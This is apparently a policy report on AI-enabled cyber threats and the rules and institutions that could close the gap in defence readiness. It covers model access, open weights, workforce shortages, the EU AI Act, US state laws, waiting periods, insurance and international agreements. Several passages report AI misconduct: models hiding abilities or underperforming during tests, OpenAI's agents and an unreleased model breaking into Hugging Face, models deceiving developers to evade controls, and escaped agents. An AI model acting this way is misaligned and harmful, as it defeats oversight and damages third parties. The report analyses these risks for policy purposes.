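Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. Ethiopia's power stations can generate roughly 9,500 megawatts, slightly less than the capacity OpenAI has committed to for its Stargate project.

A determined state can build a model as capable as last year's for much less than the original cost, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of skill about every eight months. But it would still spend millions on a model roughly equivalent to those Chinese companies release for free.

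### Guarantees, and models run at home

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to give up on training frontier models and combine several cheaper protections instead. They want standing guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if access is cut off.

Such a guarantee would help with routine delays like ENISA's. I doubt it would hold in an emergency, because a government that thinks a model is too dangerous for its own citizens is unlikely to keep it running for foreigners. Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it after that. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own system, Galileo. Europe could at least expect its satellites to work for many years, whereas a frontier model falls behind within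 months.

Countries also have to give something in exchange for guarantees. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. Unlike most countries, the Netherlands and Taiwan have something to bargain with, because the Netherlands has the company that leads the world in machines for making advanced chips and Taiwan has the factories.

A country can also run models at home, on computers the state controls. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and essential services. It protects a country only if it holds a copy of the model. Abdillahi points out that American export law generally applies to the company and the technology wherever the server is, so an order like the one in June could also shut down an Anthropic data centre in Lagos. Most of the chips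 are American too, but those a country already owns would keep working after an export ban.

A model that a country runs domestically will usually be weaker than the best closed ones. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts, deciding which patches come first and reviewing code, doesn't need the newest model. In the British government's trial, many models did about equally well at finding flaws. The gap matters more when a country wants to know what the strongest attackers can do to its power grid. As a compromise, Leicht recommends in *Import Imperatives* that countries run weaker models at home and buy the best ones from several foreign suppliers.

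### Open weights and China's draft export controls

Open-weight models make it affordable for countries to run AI domestically and give them a fallback if there is another shutdown. But the best ones are Chinese, and both countries that produce these models could make the next ones harder to get.

After reports in July that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies protested, and a coalition that included Microsoft and NVIDIA did the same two days later. If the United States pressed its allies to adopt such a ban, they could lose the models they were keeping as a fallback against US restrictions.

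China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It applies to deploying restricted models overseas but not to using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

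The draft is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which cut off online access. A foreign hospital could keep using a Chinese model over the internet, where the company or the Chinese government can cut it off at any time. Giving the hospital a copy to run on its own computers, which nobody could take back, might require a licence. So the draft would do little harm to a country that already has the models it needs, but it could make the next generation less reliable as insurance. Open releases haven't stopped, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, after the draft came out.

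Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise governments to store the model parameters themselves, keep enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching from a foreign service to their own copy. At the prices above, even a fairly poor country could afford one such installation, though not one large enough for all its hospitals and utilities.

### Acting together or choosing a side

Countries that can't afford much alone could pool their money and bargaining power. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers, countries with some international weight that are not superpowers, can either align with a superpower or coordinate with each other, and that coordination is what gives them agency. It draws on earlier cyber crises in which such countries did better when they worked together.

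*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026), an earlier paper from the same think tank, sets out the case for aligning fully with the United States or China. A country that does so can ask for guaranteed access, security and lower costs in return, and it doesn't have to spread its resources over many partners. But in June, the closest US allies lost access to Fable 5 as fast as everyone else, which makes the promise of guaranteed access much less convincing.

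Middle powers also find it hard to coordinate. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* observes that they share no ideology and often have conflicting interests, so they tend to form small coalitions for particular purposes. Even the EU struggles to agree. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, only in late June because France had at first objected. Japan and South Korea had already signed. Brookings sees this as evidence that countries drift towards Washington when they have built nothing of their own.

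Computing power that countries pool is slow to build, and the planned amounts are smaller than they sound. In November the president of the European Commission said the EU planned seven "gigafactories", or large AI data centres, for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. If each had roughly 100,000 chips, as originally planned, the seven together would have about 700,000. A single American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 550,000.

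Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate for access as a bloc, through the African Union or a regional body, because shared computing capacity could take five to ten years to build. She concedes that such institutions are slow. The EU needed five months, even with a far larger market. A model might be out of date by the time an African bloc agreed on its demands, so a lasting agreement about future models would be worth more than access to any current one.

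Small coalitions look more promising for buying and testing. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes shared procurement, standards and verification. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, including skilled staff, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Ten countries splitting the cost of a $30 million team equally would pay $3 million each. They could use the same test results even if they disagreed about China.

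### Access without staff to use it

Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, an October article in Just Security, connects access to models like Mythos with institutional capacity, which in cyber defence means having people and organisations able to use what they get. Staff counts suggest how much this matters:

| Country | Cyber security workers, 2023 | People per worker |
|---|---|---|
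| United States | 482,985 | about 700 |
| South Africa | 57,269 | about 1,100 |
| Nigeria | 8,352 | about 27,000 |

The counts, which Gorsky cites from the professional body ISC2, are three years old. Even if Nigeria had tripled its number of specialists since then, it would have only about one for every 9,000 people. South Africa's number of specialists per person is much closer to that of the United States than to Nigeria's, so a single policy for "Africa" would suit neither South Africa nor Nigeria.

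Suppose a Nigerian ministry got a restricted model for three months and found 400 flaws, about as many as the British government found in its trial. If its staff could check and repair five a week, they would fix 65 and be left with a list of 335 open flaws that an attacker could steal and use. The ministry would still benefit, because it could fix the worst flaws first and disconnect the servers it couldn't repair. But hiring two more technicians might protect it better than getting a stronger model.

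Access also can't help much with software the ministry bought abroad, because only the maker can repair it. The ministry depends on somebody else to find the flaws in that software and on its own staff to install the patches. Having its own access helps most with local software, such as a national identity system or a mobile-money service, which American companies have little reason to check.

Since November, lack of permission has explained less of the gap, because a ministry in Abuja or Nairobi can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking anyone. Attackers can too, and they may find it easier than the ministry does to rent chips and hire skilled people. BusinessDay reported that Toluwani Akinniyi, a security consultant in Nigeria, called the June restrictions a wake-up call about relying on foreign AI. He is right about the risk, but even with its own model, Nigeria would have the same shortage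 of people to act on the model's findings.

Sovereignty projects can even increase this dependence. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026), an Oxford article apparently by the same scholar as the Just Security article, concludes from research in Kenya that digital sovereignty doesn't always increase autonomy and sometimes reduces it. Kenya's planned geothermal-powered data-centre campus shows how that could happen, since it relies on foreign partners, platforms and hardware. Kenya would host the campus and pay for its electricity, but others could still decide what runs there.

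Training people avoids that problem, although it takes years and some of them will leave for better pay abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski's last layer, basic security, is quicker. They judge that a poor state almost certainly gets more protection by spending a pound on patching, passwords and monitoring than by spending it on training a model. Training a frontier model is a bad buy for nearly everyone, though. The choice between basic security and cheap open-weight models is harder, and it depends on staff. A hospital in Lagos with one technician should probably have that technician install the file-transfer program's patch before running any model.

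## Which rules and institutions could close the gap between capability and readiness?

A law can make OpenAI test a model or make the supplier of a hospital's file-transfer program write a patch, and the hospital has no power to do either. The European Union already has laws of both kinds, while the United States has a few state laws, some bills in Congress and many voluntary promises.

### Testing and safety cases

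In Britain and the United States, developers choose whether to let outsiders test a model before release. ARI argues that a law should require this testing, because a company's own rules can be vague enough to ignore. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "high" cyber rating in the company's framework, and critics alleged that OpenAI released it without some of the safeguards that rating called for.

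ARI also wants developers to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and the aviation and energy industries have long relied on them. One for the public version of GPT-6 Astra might look like this:

- Claim: Ordinary customers can't get working exploits from the model often enough to cause serious harm.
- Evidence: With its usual safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for the kind of exploit that proves a flaw is real. Four outside firms found no serious jailbreak.
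- Assumptions: Nobody steals the parameters, attackers are no more persistent than the four firms, and Astra didn't hide its abilities during the tests.

Writing down the assumptions lets a regulator see which ones to question. Here, the regulator would want evidence for the last one, since OpenAI itself doubts that it could catch a model that secretly underperformed.

Nobody has good evidence yet for some claims about how AI models will behave. AISI told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). A developer therefore can't honestly claim that its agents will never try to attack strangers, only that its network would stop them, which testers can check.

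Outside testing has a mixed record. Testers missed the hole in Fable 5's safeguards, and the Zero Energy results came long after Astra's release. Testers would miss a lot in two weeks, but a three-month test would delay defenders' access to a useful model. Taxpayers fund AISI's work. A law could make developers pay instead, as drug companies pay regulators to review new medicines.

### The EU's AI Act

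The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including with mock attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents. The same duties apply to open-weight models above the threshold, whereas the White House framework exempts them.

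The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can examine models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work for Astra, but not for the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

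Enforcement has started slowly. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). To study a single incident, METR's three investigators had to delegate most of their reading to an AI model, so 36 people won't be able to examine every frontier model on the European market in depth.

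The office also depends on learning about incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission now has channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies. Whistleblowers could matter most for models that the public never sees. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research model, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even such models may fall under the act.

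### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. They have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, a small sum for a company like OpenAI, for each violation.

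The law's most useful effect is to strengthen the companies' voluntary rules. A developer that breaks its own published framework now also breaks state law. OpenAI could still loosen its definition of "Critical", for example, but a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee the developers. Neither law lets the state block a release, and neither adds much work for large developers, because the leading companies were already publishing most of the documents. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so requiring a company to publish a safety plan isn't enough to make it contain its agents.

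### Congress and Amodei's proposal

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before release. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Congress still hadn't passed any new AI law when AI companies renewed their pleas for one on 30 November 2026. Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the main companies agreed in September to police themselves under a voluntary accord signed at the White House.

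The outline Amodei published that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further than the accord. He wants a law that would require developers to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and to submit to outside tests. Evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training as well as releases, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he thinks would be neither feasible nor desirable.

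For cyber models, the power to block matters most. Amodei wants its use to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which is how the June shutdown looked from outside. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters agree that the government should have this power, but they doubt that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is still too weak.

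Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave existing liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points. If complying with a federal checklist protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would have little reason to do anything not on the list.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that small companies can't absorb the fixed costs that large ones can. Compliance that cost $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes the plan from the other side. He points out that Anthropic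 is currently winning the race it wants to slow down, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

Sacks is right about small companies, but a law can exempt them, as California's revenue threshold does. Dangerous smaller models are a harder problem, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. A threshold based on measured cyber skill would cover those models, but it would require testing more of them. Karpf's objection is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the law, but a weak reason to reject outside testing, which would burden Anthropic as much as any other company. The waiting period would also be hardest on the company with the strongest model.

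### How much time do the delays buy?

Anthropic has started to follow parts of its own proposal. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off pretraining its next model by about six weeks, until at least January, to deal with safety and security concerns. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on further capabilities.

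The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it suspects that this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. By the same forecasts, the waiting periods would do more if a developer kept to them throughout the coming period of rapid progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
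|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks later | not estimated separately; 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little by waiting because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress speeds up, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

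None of these forecasts measures how much time a hospital gets to make repairs. The hospital needs to finish them before attackers get a stronger model, so delaying a release helps more directly than pausing research. But even six full weeks would be short compared with the 21 weeks a slow repair can take.

### Choosing who gets access

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that under the trusted-partner system created by the June executive order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure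 buildings, cleared staff and government contracts, so the cost to taxpayers would be modest.

The centres don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess, which is an advantage over most private testing firms. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would designate them, and it includes both the NSA and the office that had the dispute with Anthropic. The centres would be good at catching technical errors but would struggle to expose a political decision.

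Under the second change, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The maker of the hospital's file-transfer program could then show that hundreds of hospitals depend on it, even though the company is too small for federal officials to know about. Publishing criteria takes months and costs almost nothing. The criteria would help less if the government applied them in secret, and a small company would still need staff who could use the model.

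Neither the executive order nor the companies' schemes give a rejected applicant an independent appeal. Europe's Digital Services Act lets people take a dispute with an online platform to a certified outside body. The platform pays most of the cost but doesn't have to accept the result. An appeal body for AI access could work the same way, and even non-binding decisions would show whether a company keeps refusing competent researchers. The body would need secure procedures, because an applicant may have to reveal an unpatched flaw to explain why they need the model.

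Companies that rent out computing power could also check their users. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Few criminals own a cluster that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so such a rule might catch those who rent chips to run it. It would not stop a state that has its own chips, and a criminal with a stolen identity might get through. Cloud companies would pay for the checks and probably pass the cost on to customers.

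### Duties for software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to the makers of software and connected devices, so it can help no matter which AI model an attacker uses. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. The warning goes to a national response team and normally to ENISA. The national team passes it on to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

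This could help the hospital before any patch exists. If criminals in Portugal start using the file-transfer flaw, Germany's national team can tell a German hospital to disconnect the server. But the maker first has to know about the attacks. The duty also doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited, so it leaves out nearly all of the roughly 4,460 flaws that Anthropic has reported and maintainers haven't patched.

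A shared collection of reports on exploited flaws is also an attractive target for thieves and spies. In exceptional cases, a national team can delay passing a report on, which makes a leak less likely but leaves other countries' hospitals uninformed for longer.

The act's main security duties don't apply until December 2027 (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). Makers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. These duties address late repair, which caused the most damage in the worked example with 1,000 flaws. Browser makers have already shown that much faster repair is possible.

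Products already on the market by then have to meet these duties only if their makers substantially modify them. The old file-transfer program would therefore fall under the reporting rules but not the security rules. Makers will pass some of the cost of the work on to customers, and a small maker might abandon a product rather than pay. The main duties don't apply to volunteers who write open-source code without selling it. However, ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that open-source "stewards", the organisations that support such projects, must report exploited flaws if they are involved in developing the product.

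GOLD EAGLE, the American clearinghouse for software flaws, could greatly reduce the number of duplicate reports that maintainers have to sort through. Anthropic's ledger alone contains about 1,650 duplicates, and a single shared list would let companies see that they had found the same flaw before each of them reported it. But GOLD EAGLE's funding is uncertain, and companies may withhold reports because the NSA has a role in the system.

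Some flaws have no manufacturer to patch them. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that an emergency review group now exists. The group shows that experts can organise quickly when a discovery affects everyone, although replacing a weak standard in hospitals' equipment would still take years.

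### Paying for repair

More funding can speed up repair without a new AI law. Suppose a skilled programmer can check and fix two flaws a week, or about 100 a year. Clearing the backlog of 4,460 flaws reported by Anthropic would take 45 people one year. At $150,000 each, they would cost less than $7 million, compared with the $100 million in free model use that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing.

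Real repairs would cost more, because strangers have to learn each project's code and thousands of other findings still need review. Even at ten times the price, governments or the companies that build products on free software could easily afford the work. Germany has paid open-source maintainers through its Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022. Such money could go to well-known projects while an obscure one with a single overworked volunteer may never apply.

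Poorly funded utilities and hospitals need money for equipment as well as staff. The British government has put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The sum is substantial, but the three purposes compete for it, and a ministry may be more interested in funding a new AI tool than in replacing a council's old server.

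Shared defence teams are probably the best value for small organisations. Someone has to watch for alarms all 168 hours of the week, which takes about five employees for each person on duty, so a team of ten could keep two people on duty at all times. At $150,000 per employee, the team would cost $1.5 million a year. If 50 water utilities shared it, each would pay $30,000, which is less than it would cost any of them to hire one specialist. Wales has run such a team for its councils and fire services since 2024.

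Steady funding is hard to get. The main information-sharing centre for American states and towns began charging for membership in October 2025, after CISA stopped funding it, and the towns that most need help may be the first to drop out. A shared team can also spread an attack if it has access to all its clients' systems. In 2021 criminals exploited a flaw in Kaseya's remote-management software, which IT companies used to manage their customers' computers, and reached as many as 1,500 businesses.

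### Reporting what went wrong

The British government is trying to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, which is sensible because the Kaseya attack spread through such companies. The operators would bear most of the cost.

The bill doesn't cover government services, even though Burnham said that a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had probably involved AI tools. The government has promised only an amendment that commits it to review whether the bill should cover them.

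AI companies need different reporting rules, because the early signs of trouble appear inside their own networks. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls. A legal dispute over whether that part applies could outlast the 15-day deadline.

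A better rule would cover near misses. If OpenAI had reported any of the warning signs its staff saw from May onwards, outside experts could have been brought in before the attack on Hugging Face. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots report their own mistakes in return for some protection from punishment. AI companies would probably report more with similar protection, though that protection shouldn't cover an attack on someone else.

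Incident reporting helps only if companies notice the incidents and someone reads the reports. Thousands of trivial reports would overload a regulator with 36 evaluators, much as they can overload a maintainer.

### Liability and insurance

Sacks thinks developers themselves should make their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Liability is the obvious way to hold them to that without a regulator. California's suit against OpenAI will test existing law, but a ruling could take years. Under liability, a developer also pays only after the harm, and only if the victim can show what caused it.

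A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply by 9 December 2026, will make some of these claims easier by treating software as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Missing security updates can count as a defect. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured because a hospital's systems failed might win compensation, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law.

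Insurance could work faster. An insurer can refuse to cover a hospital that leaves its file-transfer server open to the internet, or charge less to one that patches its software within days. This gives hospital managers a financial reason to act now.

AI could make many break-ins happen at once, which is a problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a break-in that costs $1 million. If the break-ins are independent, the insurer can expect ten a year. The chance of more than 20 is below 1 in 500, so a reserve of $20 million is almost always enough. But if all the hospitals use the same program and one exploit opens every server, the insurer can expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer may go bankrupt in the second.

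Insurers exclude some of the worst cases. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, but New Jersey courts rejected that argument. Lloyd's of London has since required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. A hospital could therefore find that its policy doesn't cover the attack it feared most. Governments could cover such losses, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002. Taxpayers would then carry the risk, so the government would have to require basic security in return.

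### The Manchester Compact

National rules don't stop a developer in another country. Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four principles: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from criminals. The compact is still a proposal. AISI is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham hopes for agreement at the summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

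The summit comes late for cyber defence. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra at least six months before the summit. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may need to start on safeguards sooner. Yet he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, and has set no timetable for the bill.

Countries can agree on principles without checking on each other, but they would need to verify a promise to hold back a dangerous model. Inspectors would have to know who has enough chips to train such a model and how they are using them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between serving customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and that an independent auditor check the figures.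 Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. They could do this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the parameters, if they had access to the computers running the model.

Cyber skill is especially hard to monitor because a developer can improve it by training an existing model further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, which is much easier to hide than building a new model. Governments are also unlikely to let foreign inspectors see how their intelligence agencies use models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies acknowledge that the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build them.

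Modest agreements between the United States and China are easier to reach than larger ones, which would depend on trust that neither country has much of. Amodei notes that the two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline needs no inspectors, and it could stop one country from mistaking the actions of an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

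### Which rules depend on others

Officials with the power to block a release need results from outside testing. Without them, they have to guess, as the Commerce Department may have done in June. Testing requires access to the model and enough skilled staff. Restricted access requires money for repairs, because fair criteria for choosing trusted partners are of little use if those partners can't repair what they find. Insurers need incident reports to price the risk, and courts need them because victims can't sue over attacks that nobody disclosed.

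The Manchester Compact depends on national law. A government can't credibly promise that its companies will submit to independent checks if it can't require them to. Britain's plan to settle the principles first and legislate later therefore seems to be in the wrong order, although a draft agreement might help ministers pass the law.

Governments can start paying maintainers, replacing old equipment and setting up shared defence teams while they debate the other measures in the table, because these three depend on hardly any of the others.

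| Mechanism | Risk it reduces | Time it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and safety cases | Release with weak safeguards | Weeks to months per model | Tests can miss jailbreaks and hidden abilities |
| Power to block a release | One careless developer deciding for everyone | Already law in the EU; needs an act of Congress in the US | Can't recall downloaded models |
| Waiting period for new models | AI research speeding up beyond control | 60 to 90 days per model, once law | Research continues with the previous model |
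| Published criteria and outside assessors | Unfair or mistaken choice of partners | Months | Assessors may depend on the government |
| User checks and appeals | Misuse by customers; wrongful refusals | Months | Miss attackers with their own chips |
| EU reporting of exploited flaws | Slow warnings to users | In force since September 2026 | Covers only flaws already in use by attackers |
| EU security duties for software | Flaws and late patches in new products | From December 2027, then years | Leave out most older products |
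| US clearinghouse | Duplicate reports and badly ordered repairs | Running since July 2026 | Uncertain funding; possible use for espionage |
| Money for maintainers and utilities | Late repairs | Months for staff, years for equipment | Skilled people are scarce |
| Shared defence teams | Intruders that nobody notices | A year or two | One break-in can expose every client |
| Incident reporting | Repeated accidents and hidden breaches | Partly in force | Companies can't report what they don't notice |
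| Liability | Carelessness by developers and software makers | Years per case | Pays only after the harm |
| Insurance | Neglect of basic security | One policy renewal | Excludes some of the largest attacks |
| Manchester Compact | Competition between countries to cut corners | November 2027 at the earliest | Nobody can yet verify the larger promises |
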